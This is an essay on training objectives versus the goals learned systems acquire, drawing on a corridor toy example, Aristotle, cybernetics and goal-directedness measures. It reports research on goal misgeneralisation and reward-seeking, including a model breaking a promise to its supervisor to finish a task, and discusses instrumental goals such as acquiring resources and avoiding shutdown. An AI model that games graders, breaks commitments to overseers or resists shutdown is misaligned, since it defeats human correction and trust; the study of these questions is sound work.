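# Training Objectives and the Goals of Learned Systems

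## Three things called the goal of a trained system

Machine learning is a way to make software without writing out the rules it will follow. Engineers define a score, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the program to improve it. Chess programs, image classifiers and the language models behind chatbots are all made this way. Because every adjustment is meant to improve the score, people tend to call the score the system's goal. They say that a chess program's goal is to win and that a classifier's goal is to make few errors. Whether the finished program has that goal is a separate question that matters for AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend.

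People use the word "goal" for three different things. The specified objective is the reward or loss that designers write down and that training uses to score the system. The mechanism is the process that turns the system's inputs into actions. In a neural network, this is the computation that the weights (the network's adjustable numbers) carry out. The end is what the system acts for the sake of, if it acts for the sake of anything. Aristotle called an end that explains a thing its "final cause". An end that a system acquires in training is a learned goal, whether or not it matches the specified objective.

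Another meaning of "goal" is what the designers intended, which can differ from the training objective even before training starts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them, but no more often correct. The score was a poor measure of what people wanted. Even if it had measured exactly what they wanted, it would still be unclear what a system trained on it would aim at, as a very small example shows.

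### A corridor with a lamp

In a simple example, five cells form a row, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a lamp in cell 5. A simulated agent starts in cell 1 and moves one cell left or right at each step. If it moves into an end wall, it stays where it is. Reaching the lamp gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and every other step gives 0. The agent's inputs include its own position, the lamp's position, and a counter on the wall that shows the reward so far.

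The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Before training, it might be a coin flip in every cell. The agent receives a reward at each step, and the return is the sum of these rewards over a whole run, usually with later ones counting for less. With a discount of 0.9 per step, an agent that walks straight to the lamp receives a reward of 1 on the fourth step, for a return of 0.9³, or about 0.73. An agent that doubles back once needs six steps and gets 0.59, so the best policy moves right in every cell. Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to push a policy towards higher return.

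Supervised learning uses correct answers supplied in advance. For the corridor, these would be pairs such as "cell 3, right", and the score would be a loss, a measure of error that training reduces. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer. The loss is 0.69 if the network gave "right" a probability of one half, and 0.11 if it gave nine tenths. Language models are first trained this way, with the next word of a text as the correct answer, and developers usually add reinforcement learning afterwards.

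Both kinds of training change the network through gradient updates. The procedure works out whether slightly increasing each weight would make the score better or worse, then shifts all the weights a little in the better direction. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) points out that in many reinforcement learning algorithms, the data for these updates are records of a situation, an action, a reward and the situation that followed. In the corridor, the record that matters most is (cell 4, right, 1, cell 5).

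The training distribution is the range of situations that training draws on and how often each comes up. Here it is about as narrow as it could be, because the lamp is always in cell 5, reaching it always moves the counter, and the agent always starts at the left-hand end.

### Three ends that fit the same walk

After enough updates, the agent walks to the lamp every time. Its goal may be to reach the lamp, to go right, or to make the reward register, which in this corridor means getting the counter to show 1 by any available route. All three goals predict the same four moves, so watching another million runs would not favour any of them. The training records don't help either, because the step from cell 4 to cell 5 took the agent right, put it on the lamp and moved the counter, and the recorded 1 applies equally to all three.

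Shah and colleagues call a system's behaviour consistent with a goal, in a given setting, if the behaviour can be seen as doing the task set by that goal well there. They allow several goals to be consistent with the same behaviour, and they do not require the system to represent a goal internally. By that standard, the corridor agent has all three goals. This is a fair description of the agent's training, but it does not help predict what the agent will do in other settings.

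Telling the candidates apart requires changing the corridor so that they imply different moves. In one test, the agent starts in cell 3, where it can go either way, and the lamp is in cell 1, still linked to the counter. An agent whose end is to go right heads for cell 5. An agent whose end is the lamp goes left, and so does one whose end is the counter, because the lamp is still the way to move it. Separating the lamp from the counter takes a second test, with the lamp in cell 5, its link to the counter cut, and a plate in cell 1 that moves the counter when the agent steps on it.

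| Candidate end | Lamp in cell 1, still moves the counter | Lamp in cell 5, plate in cell 1 moves the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the lamp | left | right |
| Go right | right | right |
| Make the reward register | left | left |

Each candidate has its own pair of results. An agent that went right in the first corridor and left in the second would fit none of them. A person came up with the three candidates, so the list may well be incomplete.

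The plate test has a catch. An agent whose end is the counter will go to the plate only if it has some way of knowing what the plate does. Without that knowledge it will walk to the lamp as it always has, and an observer will wrongly conclude that it cares about lamps. (It is also worth asking which number the agent is after. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* separates the reward stored in a log file from the reward that the update uses, and a system could raise the stored number without doing anything to strengthen its own behaviour.)

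With language models, experimenters can supply the missing knowledge. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) gave models further training on synthetic documents about what the grader (whatever scores the model's output) rewards. They then put the models in situations where the grader's supposed preference clashed with what users or developers want. In one, a model had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish a task. A late training snapshot of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. As in the plate test, the experimenters moved the reward, made sure the system knew, and checked whether its behaviour followed.

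The lamp test also has a close counterpart in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The experimenters trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agents generally ignored it and ran capably to the end, a failure now known as goal misgeneralisation. That ruled out the coin as the goal but left at least two candidates, moving right and reaching the end wall, so the experimenters made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through. The equivalent test in the corridor would be to add cells beyond cell 5 and see whether the agent stops.

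Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) give a definition that covers tests of this kind in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call each possible layout of an environment a level, and write both the true goal and the rival "proxy" goal as reward functions. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing by a margin C if some policy optimal for the proxy earns a return on the true goal more than C below the best possible.

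Suppose the true goal is the lamp and the proxy is going right, scored +1 for each step right and −1 for each step left. The training corridor is then non-distinguishing, because moving right everywhere is optimal for both. If the lamp is in cell 1 and the agent starts in cell 3, the best return on the true goal is 0.9, for reaching the lamp on the second step. A policy that is optimal for the proxy earns 0 on the true goal, so this level is distinguishing for any margin below 0.9. Our corridor agent was trained only on non-distinguishing levels, which, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues observe, never give training a signal against optimal pursuit of the proxy.

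### When training stops

This does little harm during training, because the candidates coincide in every situation that comes up and later updates can correct the agent's mistakes. Those corrections end when training stops. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) notes that from this point the learned algorithm's direct output no longer depends on the objective. If someone deleted the reward code, the agent would still walk to cell 5. Its behavior in an unfamiliar corridor depends on whatever mechanism training has left in the weights.

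Different mechanisms could have produced the same perfect record. One is in effect a table with the entry "right" for every cell. Another compares the agent's position with the lamp's and steps towards the lamp. A third simulates several routes and takes the shortest one that reaches the lamp. If the lamp is moved, the table still sends the agent right, while the other two mechanisms send it to the lamp's new position. So training on the same objective can produce agents with different ends, and agents that share an end, as the second and third do, can still use different mechanisms to reach it.

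Hubinger and colleagues would say that only the planner among these agents has a goal. They hold that a system optimises for something only if it searches through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap optimises for nothing because it runs no search, even though people optimised it to keep water in the bottle. Shah and colleagues use a looser standard, under which the table could also have a goal. No experiment on the corridor will resolve this disagreement, because it is about what makes something an end. Under either standard, the agent's goal might differ from its objective.

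*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes instead between success metrics, which guide learning, and target states, which the system acts to bring about. On this account, if a system has a training cut-off, its basic target states are fixed at that point. A system that goes on learning in use keeps revising them in response to new reward, so the objective continues to affect its behaviour. Developers build most current models with a clean break between training and use, but not every learner need have one.

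Where the break does hold, an observer most needs to know what end the system pursues. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment (use after training), depending on the motive. For example, a model might game its tests because it seeks reward in general, or because it has a patchwork of narrower motives that happened to suit those tests. The scores would look the same. But a capable reward-seeker would have reason to try inventive new ways of getting reward whenever they became available, while the patchwork probably would not carry over to strategies that had not been trained.

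### Does the system aim at its objective?

One view is that reward is the agent's goal by definition. It rests on the reward hypothesis, the claim that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton* that in this framework "the right thing to do is the thing that gets you reward". On this view, an agent that walks past the lamp has done badly at its goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out to specify exactly what goals must be like for the hypothesis to hold, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the assumptions that researchers should relax.

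Others answer that the objective only shapes the system. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* reports the metaphor that reward "chisels" patterns of computation into the network. On this view, the 1 in cell 5 only made some moves more probable than others. The resulting agent may have a goal that concerns lamps or directions, or it may have nothing that deserves to be called a goal. A system could still end up with reward as its goal, but that would be one possible result of training and would need its own explanation.

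The remaining view is that no answer holds for every system, so people have to examine each one. Hubinger and colleagues lean towards this view when they call it a non-trivial matter whether an AI system optimises for anything. Højmark and colleagues found variation that fits this view. In an unmodified copy of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, changing the model's beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour in the grader's favour by 33% on average. In a copy they had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring, the shift was 86%.

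## Final causes and the ends of made things

Whether the corridor agent has a goal depends partly on what an end is. In *Physics* (about 350 BC), Aristotle treated ends as one of four kinds of cause. His word for cause, *aitia*, is broader than the English word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* suggests thinking of an Aristotelian cause as a type of explanation, an answer to a "why" question.

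A bronze statue has all four causes. The material cause is what it is made of, the bronze. The formal cause is what makes it the thing it is, in this case its shape. The efficient cause is the source of the change that turned a lump of metal into a statue. Aristotle thought it more exact to name the art of bronze-casting here than the sculptor, because the art explains how the statue came about. Other facts about the sculptor, such as being somebody's daughter, do not explain it. The final cause is what the work was for. The sculptor makes a model, prepares a mould and melts the bronze, all for the sake of the finished statue.

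An event's efficient cause is what brings it about, and its final cause is what it is for, so an explanation in terms of one doesn't compete with an explanation in terms of the other. In Aristotle's example, people went to war because there had been a raid, and also so that they might rule. "Because of an insult to their ambassador" would compete with the raid, since both are accounts of what set the war off. Two things can even cause each other in these different ways. Hard work produces fitness, and fitness is the purpose of the hard work.

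The corridor agent stepped right from cell 3 because its weights, set by earlier updates, turned its inputs into that move. Someone could trace all of this and still ask what the step was for. The trace would be useful evidence for answering that question. If the mechanism turned out to be a table with "right" in every cell, "for the lamp" would look like a poor answer. The question may also have no answer. Aristotle held that a lunar eclipse has no final cause and is fully explained by the earth blocking the sun's light from the moon.

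Aristotle did not think that having an end requires a mind. He says that spiders make webs and plants send their roots down for nourishment without deliberating, and adds that "Art does not deliberate". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets even his statue example this way, since the steps of casting can be explained by the statue they lead to, without mentioning anyone's beliefs or desires. By this standard a system could have an end without running any search, so Hubinger and colleagues require more than Aristotle did.

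### The argument about teeth

Most earlier thinkers had used only material and efficient causes, so Aristotle had to argue that nature contains ends at all. He starts with the best case against it. Vapour rises, cools, turns to water and falls as rain. The rain may make corn grow or spoil it on the threshing floor, but it does not fall in order to do either. The same might be true of teeth. Perhaps the front ones come up sharp and the back ones broad because of their materials, and this happens to suit tearing and grinding. On this account, animals whose parts happened to fit together survived, and the others died out, like the "man-faced ox-progeny" that the earlier philosopher Empedocles had imagined.

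Aristotle's reply goes roughly as follows:

1. Teeth come up in this useful arrangement always, or for the most part.
2. Coincidences do not happen always or for the most part.
3. Such things come about either by coincidence or for an end.
4. So teeth come up for an end.

The second step rests on his account of chance. A man who is collecting money for a feast goes somewhere on other business and happens to get the money there. This is chance because he didn't know he would get the money there, though he would have gone for it if he had known. If he always went there when collecting, nobody would call it chance.

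The third step is weak because, as worded, it proves too much. Aristotle himself says that frequent rain in winter is no coincidence, so the argument would imply that winter rain falls for an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a narrower and better reading, on which what needs explaining is a regular *benefit*. Material processes might explain why front teeth always come up sharp, but they would leave it a coincidence that sharp front teeth are regularly what the animal needs, and calling it a coincidence doesn't explain it. If teeth grow as they do for the sake of biting and chewing, that explains the match.

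Even on this reading, as the encyclopedia points out, the argument presents ends in nature as the best explanation of something the rival view leaves unexplained. It does not prove that nature has ends, because its strength depends on which other explanations are available, and natural selection adds one. Suppose teeth vary, animals with useful teeth leave more offspring, and the offspring inherit the teeth. Then sharp front teeth are common now partly because they were useful, so the match between their shape and their use is not a coincidence, even though nothing had to aim at it. Empedocles' story, as Aristotle tells it, includes variation and dying out but not inheritance, so it can't explain why each new generation grows the same useful teeth.

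A correspondent pointed the passage out to Charles Darwin. Darwin Online's comparison of the editions of *On the Origin of Species* includes a footnote, present from 1866 onwards, in which Darwin sees natural selection "shadowed forth" in Aristotle's words and remarks how little Aristotle understood it. Darwin had missed that Aristotle was setting out an opponent's view in order to reject it. Later accounts of function take up the further dispute over whether selection does away with the purposes of teeth or explains how teeth come to have them.

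Training affects the argument in a similar way. The corridor agent reaches the lamp every time because the updates strengthened the moves that led to reward. This is enough to explain why its success is no coincidence, whether or not the agent walks for the sake of the lamp. Gradient updates are not blind variation, but that difference doesn't change the point. Reliable success in training shows that something connects the behaviour to the score, but not that the agent has an end of its own.

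### What an end requires

Aristotle also asked what sort of necessity there is in things that come about for an end. A saw is for cutting, so it must have teeth of a certain kind, and to have such teeth it must be iron. The iron is necessary only if there is to be a saw. Aristotle calls this hypothetical necessity. An end cannot come about without what it requires, but what it requires can exist without the end, as iron can exist without becoming a saw.

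He compares it with the mistake of saying that a wall has stones at the bottom and wood at the top because heavy things sink and light things rise. The wall could not exist without heavy stones, but the stones are there because people build it for an end, which is to shelter and protect what is inside.

In a corridor of numbered cells, an agent must pass through cell 3 to get from cell 1 to a lamp in cell 5, but not to reach a lamp in cell 2. Which steps are necessary depends on both the end and the surroundings, but neither makes the agent take them. Similarly, saws need iron, but a carpenter who doesn't know this will make a useless one. Something else has to supply the means, such as a craftsman's skill, a plan, or a long history of selection or training.

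### The charge of backward causation

Final causes have a bad reputation in science. The usual complaint is that they seem to make a later event cause an earlier one, as when a man walks for the sake of his future health. Von Glasersfeld (1990), in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, quotes the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who called the supposed belief that future events are "active agents in their own realization" a kind of superstition.

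An action can be for the sake of an end that never occurs, so "for the sake of" cannot mean that a future event acts on the present. Aristotle mentions a man who takes a walk to move his bowels. If nothing happens, people say he walked in vain. His walk still had an end, but an event that never occurred can't have caused the walk.

That leaves the question of what makes the walk, while it is happening, a walk for that end. Von Glasersfeld answers it by dividing final causation into two notions. In the first, the cause of a present change lies in the future, as when people suppose that some ultimate good draws the whole world towards it. He rejects this notion as useless to science because nobody has experienced the ultimate good or any steps that led to it.

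An example of the second notion is someone who jogs for their health. They came to believe that jogging improves health, which is an ordinary belief about an efficient cause and its effect. They now recall that belief and want to be healthy, so they jog. A present representation built from past experience causes them to act. Von Glasersfeld's other example is a prisoner who plans an escape, guided by a present mental picture of life outside. In both cases, causes come before their effects, so this notion is compatible with ordinary science.

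Von Glasersfeld seems less convincing when he finds both notions in Aristotle. He relies partly on Aristotle's remark that hard work and fitness cause each other. But that remark distinguishes an end from a source of change, which doesn't require two senses of "end". Aristotle also had his own way of avoiding backward causation in biology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that it takes a human being to generate a human being. The adult form is the end of a child's development, but it already exists in the parent who starts the process.

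The jogging account covers only learners, so it doesn't fit teeth or roots, which have no memory. Even for learners, memory isn't enough. A toddler who has touched a hot stove avoids it afterwards only because burns are unwelcome, and von Glasersfeld says that learning what "works" requires some notion of value, however elementary. He also concedes that his account leaves out how living things solve problems when their past experience offers no solution.

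The corridor agent walks to cell 5 because earlier rewards of 1 changed its weights, and those weights now produce the walk. The reward waiting in cell 5 does not cause it. The agent that plans its route comes close to von Glasersfeld's second notion, because a representation of the outcome helps to produce its moves. The agent with the table was shaped by past consequences, but it has no such representation and does not look ahead.

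### Beds, oaks and doctors

Aristotle's distinction between natural things and made things matters a good deal for AI. Natural things, such as animals, plants and the elements, have within themselves a source of their own motion and rest. A bed or a coat doesn't, in so far as it is a bed or a coat. A bed will fall if someone drops it, but only because it is made of heavy wood. Aristotle borrows an example from the earlier thinker Antiphon, who said that if you planted a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood, not a bed.

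Their ends differ in the same way. Growing and reproducing are part of being an oak, whatever anyone wants from oaks. A bed's end is to be slept on because carpenters build beds for sleeping and people use them that way. Users do much to determine what a made thing is for. Aristotle observes that the helmsman, who uses the helm, decides what form it should have, while its maker knows which wood to use. His teacher Plato had grouped organisms with made things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology*, Plato saw living beings as the work of a divine craftsman, directed towards a good outside themselves.

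Aristotle's example of a doctor who cures himself does not fit neatly into the distinction between natural and made things. The source of the cure is inside the patient, but only because the patient happens to be a doctor, and Aristotle first uses the case to show what "by nature" does *not* mean. He adds that some artefacts can cause changes in themselves in this incidental way. Later in the same book, though, he calls a doctor doctoring himself the best illustration of how nature works, and he says that if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, it would produce ships by nature. So it matters a great deal where the know-how is, which for a bed is entirely in the carpenter but for a trained network is largely in the weights.

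### Fourie on AI systems as artefacts

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, classes AI systems as artefacts, like Aristotle's bed. They depend on natural materials such as silicon, and on human arts such as programming and machine learning to organise those materials. Silicon conducts electricity by its nature, but it has no natural tendency to maximise a reward or serve a user, just as wood has no natural tendency to be a place to sleep. Fourie concludes that people impose these ends from outside, through design, training and deployment.

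An AI system can have several such ends at once because it has layers. Hardware serves as the material for a trained model, the model for a service, and the service for an institution. People may impose a different end at each level. A training objective can conflict with what a company or its users want from the product.

Fourie uses hypothetical necessity to explain instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help it achieve other goals. Acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown are the standard worries. If training rewards long-range planning and the system then works where resources are scarce, getting more of them may become necessary for the end imposed on it, even if no designer mentioned acquiring resources. Other troublesome behaviour is accidental and arises when a training distribution, a user's request and a quirk of the infrastructure combine in a way nobody foresaw.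 Fourie argues that both kinds of behaviour are features of complex artefacts for people to manage, for example by shortening the horizon over which systems plan, rather than bugs that engineers could remove.

### Can an imposed end become the system's own?

Fourie accepts that AI systems may have rich internal dynamics and even modify themselves, but holds that they do so within imposed constraints and that their ends remain external. But a made thing such as a bed never undergoes anything like training, which starts with a network that does nothing useful and reorganises it until it does something useful. That could make an imposed end the system's own, depending on what "own" means.

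An end can come from outside and still be a thing's own. An oak gets its form from a parent oak, and a jogger may have got the idea from a doctor but now runs for health on their own account. A test that counts an end as imposed whenever it came from outside is therefore too strict, since it would make every learned goal imposed just because the training came from outside.

It makes more sense to ask what keeps the behaviour directed now. If every person disappeared, a bed would keep its shape for a while, but nothing in it would tend towards being slept on. The corridor agent that plans its route would keep going to the lamp without the reward code or any direction from a maker or user. If someone carried it back two cells, it would set off for the lamp again.

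Fourie's comparison between silicon and wood doesn't answer this, because training changes the weights and leaves the nature of the silicon alone. A bed burns because it is wood, but silicon doesn't explain why the agent walks to the lamp, since an untrained network on the same chip would wander about. The agent walks there because it is this trained network. Aristotle's own test is what a thing does in so far as it is that thing, and by that test the source of the walking is in the artefact.

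The harder case for Fourie is a system that acquires an end nobody imposed. The CoinRun agents, which ran right and ignored the coin, may be an example. Fourie could call this an accident, and the overlap between "coin" and "right" during training may well have been one. But the agents then ran right regularly and skilfully, and Aristotle does not attribute what usually happens to chance. Perhaps running right had become their end, or perhaps their behaviour had no end at all, like the eclipse. In either case, the agents did not have the end that the designers had tried to give them.

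Hypothetical necessity tells you which means an end requires, so its predictions depend on starting from the right end. Someone who took the coin to be the agents' end would have expected them to turn back for it. Likewise, you can infer resource acquisition from a training objective only if the system has learned an end that needs the same resources, and only if planning or training leads it to seek them. Fourie's conclusion may still hold, since resources are useful for a great many ends. The proposed remedy is more doubtful, because shortening the horizon in a training objective changes what that objective requires but not the ends of a system that has finished training. Developers would have to train it again or restrict what it can do.

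Fourie has a good reply, which is that an oak's ends are its own in a fuller sense. An oak feeds itself, grows and makes more oaks. The corridor network does none of this, and the procedure that built it was never part of it. Von Glasersfeld quotes a similar requirement from the philosopher van de Vijver, that a genuinely purposive system must construct the representation of its purpose itself. An outside procedure built the corridor planner's representation of the lamp. The answer is less clear for a system that keeps learning in use, because its own actions supply the experience that reshapes it, though someone else still chose the update rule.

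The two sides may never agree on what "own" means. They don't need to agree to predict a system's behaviour, because an end can organise what the system does without belonging to a living thing.

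## Purpose as a pattern in behaviour

We can look for a system's ends by studying only what it does, without settling whose ends they are. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed doing this for both animals and machines in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think about systems that act to reduce the difference between their current state and a target state. The paper helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

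The paper treats an object as a black box. The observer records its inputs and outputs and ignores its internal structure. Behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a goal. The paper defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event. For a torpedo, that might be touching the hull of a ship.

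Teleological behaviour is purposeful behaviour in which the object uses signals from the goal to measure how far off it is and correct itself. Engineers call this negative feedback. A machine that steers towards a moving light behaves teleologically. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because it is over before any new signal from the frog could change it. Some feedback is also predictive. A cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, while an amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to.

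The account led Rosenblueth and colleagues to suggest that the main function of the cerebellum, a part of the brain, is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement. A machine that overcorrects swings past its target, then swings back too far, and misses by more each time. Patients with damage to the cerebellum do something very similar when they lift a glass of water. The hand swings more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills.

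### Guns, clocks and torpedoes

Rosenblueth and colleagues argued that a machine can serve a person's purpose without having one of its own. A person can use a gun for a definite purpose, but reaching a goal is not part of how the gun works, since it fires just as well when aimed at nothing. A clock is designed for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement is not directed towards any final condition. A roulette wheel is even designed to behave purposelessly. A homing torpedo does have a purpose on this account, because it steers itself towards its target, even though people gave it that end from outside, as they gave the bed its end.

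The corridor agent that compares its position with the lamp's is like the torpedo. The agent with "right" in every entry of its table is more like the gun, since it reaches the lamp only when the lamp is on its right. If someone carries the table agent back two cells, it will return to the lamp and appear to have corrected an error, although it would have moved right anyway. Moving the target is therefore a stronger test for feedback than pushing the system off course.

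### Missing goals and too many goals

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought these definitions were far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he noted that by their definition of behaviour, a perfectly still object behaves whenever things move around it. He also doubted that anyone could identify a machine's goal without implicitly relying on human purposes. Every process reaches some final condition. A clock does when it stops at eleven, and a torpedo does when it runs out of fuel and sinks, but nobody thinks the seabed is the torpedo's goal.

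Israel Scheffler, another philosopher, added two difficulties in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959). First, the goal may not exist. A cat can wait at a hole after the mouse has gone, and people have searched for cities of gold that were never there. Their behaviour is clearly purposeful, but no mouse or city is there to send signals. Second, the same behaviour can fit several goals. A torpedo closing in on a ship is also closing in on the ship's propeller, its captain and the loudest noise in the area. It approaches all of them at once, so the feedback does not show which one is the goal. The corridor agent's behaviour was ambiguous in the same way between the lamp, the right-hand side and the counter.

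Scheffler later gave the worry about backward causation a new form, which *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról* (Rózsahegyi, 1969) discusses at length. A future collision can't send signals to the torpedo but the ship can, so the goal should be the ship, not the collision. But Rosenblueth and Wiener also allowed for machines that avoid light. A light-seeker and a light-avoider can respond to the same lamp in opposite ways, so the lamp can't be either machine's whole goal. Rózsahegyi concludes that the goal is a relation between the machine and the object, that the machine's internal structure determines which relation, and that explaining this structure leads back to the people who built it. That last step is reasonable for a torpedo, whose engineers planned its circuits, but less convincing for a trained network, because its developers chose the training procedure,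 not the resulting weights.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950), Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's objections to their earlier paper. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes what is probably their best argument, in which a car follows a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They ask what important difference it would make to the analysis if a mechanism were steering instead of a person. An onlooker could work out the goal from the way the car swerves when the man does, without knowing who or what was driving. This is a good answer to the charge that human purposes must come in from somewhere, but it doesn't help with cases where the goal is absent.

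In his second paper that year, Taylor explained purpose through desire and belief. On his account, someone acts purposefully if they want something and believe, perhaps only tacitly, that what they are doing will help to bring it about. This easily explains the case of the absent mouse, because the cat can want a mouse and be wrong about where it is. But an observer now has to find out the cat's desires and beliefs, which are neither inputs nor outputs.

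Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observed that the critics had mostly attacked black-box behaviourism and the word "teleological", while both sides accepted feedback itself on more or less intuitive grounds. His observation seems to fit the problem of the missing goal. Suppose someone fires a torpedo into an empty sea. No ship sends it signals, but an engineer who opened it up could see that the circuit would turn it towards the sound of a propeller. The feedback mechanism works and explains what the torpedo is searching for. The problem comes from defining its goal using only the signals it actually receives.

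### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett found a way to bring in beliefs and desires while still starting from behaviour. To predict a chess program's next move, you could take the physical stance and trace the voltages in the chips, which is hopeless in practice. You could take the design stance, which means finding out how the program works and assuming that it works properly. Or you could take what Dennett called the intentional stance, which means assuming that the program wants to win and knows the rules, finding the best move, and predicting that one. In general, you treat the system as rational, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

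Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and goals if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour reliably and well. A missing goal is no longer a special problem, since "it believes there is a mouse in the hole" may predict the cat's behaviour even when the hole is empty. Several goals can still fit what the system has done so far, but they can now be compared by what they predict, and its behaviour in new situations may show which predicts better.

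One objection to the intentional stance is that it works on everything. A lectern, for example, behaves exactly like a rational being that wants to stay where it is. Dennett raised this example himself, and answered that treating the lectern as an agent doesn't help people predict anything they couldn't predict already. But without the intentional stance, they would lose nearly all their ability to predict the chess program's moves.

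People disagree about how much this leaves to the observer. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, summarise the stance as roughly the claim that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. Dennett held the milder view that an observer chooses whether to take the stance, but not whether it works. He imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone, and held that they would still miss a real pattern if they did not see people as having beliefs and desires.

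### What a realist about goals objects

A realist holds that a goal is a fact about the system, and that successful prediction is only evidence of it. On this view, the intentional stance reverses the order of explanation, since assuming that the cat wants the mouse predicts its behaviour because the cat does want the mouse. The table agent and the planner make the same moves in the training corridor, so an observer who had seen them only there would predict both equally well by assuming that they want the lamp. The realist will still say that at most one of them wants it.

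Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, presses a related objection with much simpler objects. Behavioural accounts usually look for two signs of a goal. Plasticity means that the system can reach the same state from different starting points or by different routes, and persistence means that it adjusts when something knocks it off course. A marble in a bowl has both. It rolls to the bottom from any side, and if you push it away it comes back, but nobody thinks the marble is trying to get there. (Rosenblueth and Wiener had made this harder for themselves in 1950 by counting the swing of a compass needle as purposeful.)

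Bedau reviews several attempts to exclude the marble. Ernest Nagel required that independent variables govern the system. That rules out an ideal pendulum, but not one hanging from a rubber band that stretches with the temperature. Requiring two independent restoring forces rules out the rubber pendulum but lets in a steel one with a magnet underneath. If the restoring forces must also be coordinated, the magnetic pendulum fails the test, but so does the system of kidneys and muscles that keeps a mammal's blood at about 90% water, which Bedau regards as genuinely goal-directed. Bedau traces these failures to the attempt to describe goals without reference to value.

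Bedau thinks the difference between the blood and the marble does not depend on whether people take an interest in them. There are probably undiscovered forms of life that have goals even though those goals interest nobody, and caring where a marble ends up does not give it a goal.

Dennett can treat the marble like the lectern, since elementary physics already predicts where it will go. Bedau also objects that a broken system would count as directed at whatever wrong state it now maintains. This is a bad result if we want to know what a kidney is for, but it may be the right one if we want to know what a trained network will do. If the network keeps steering towards a state its designers never intended, an observer needs to know about that state, whether or not anything has malfunctioned.

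### Scoring a policy against a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases a numerical measure on Dennett's idea. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better we can predict a policy by assuming that it noisily pursues some utility function than by assuming that it chooses at random. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is.

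The calculation needs a model of noisy pursuit of a goal. For each average utility a policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues use the most random policy that achieves it, so that the model assumes as little as possible beyond that level of success. For a single choice, this gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × *U*), where *U* is the action's expected utility and β sets how reliably the agent chooses the better action. All actions are equally likely at β = 0, and as β grows the agent chooses the better one almost every time. The measure uses the β that best predicts the actual policy.

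Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a three-cell corridor with a lamp at the right end, and makes one move. Reaching the lamp is worth 1 and reaching the other end is worth 0. The agent goes right 95% of the time.

1. Under noisy pursuit, the odds of going right are e^β to 1. The actual odds are 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1, so the best β is ln 19, about 2.94.
2. With that β, the average log-probability of the agent's moves is 0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05, or about −0.20.
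3. A coin-flip model gives every move a log-probability of ln 0.5, or about −0.69.
4. The difference is about 0.49 nats. (A nat is the unit of information that comes from using natural logarithms.)

An agent that always goes right scores 0.69, the maximum for a single two-way choice. One that moves at random scores 0, because no β predicts its moves better than a coin flip. In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. An agent that goes *left* 95% of the time also scores 0.49 for the lamp, since a negative β predicts its behaviour just as well. The measure reflects how unlikely the result is to be accidental, and an agent is unlikely to avoid the lamp that reliably by accident.

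Doubling every utility makes no difference to the score, because halving β cancels it out. But the score depends a lot on the situations in which the agent acts. If the lamp is always on the right, "reach the lamp" and "go right" get the same score. Putting the lamp on a random side separates them:

| Policy | Where the lamp is | Score for reaching the lamp | Score for going right |
|---|---|---|---|
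| Right 95% of the time | Always right | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Right 95% of the time | Left or right at random | 0 | 0.49 |
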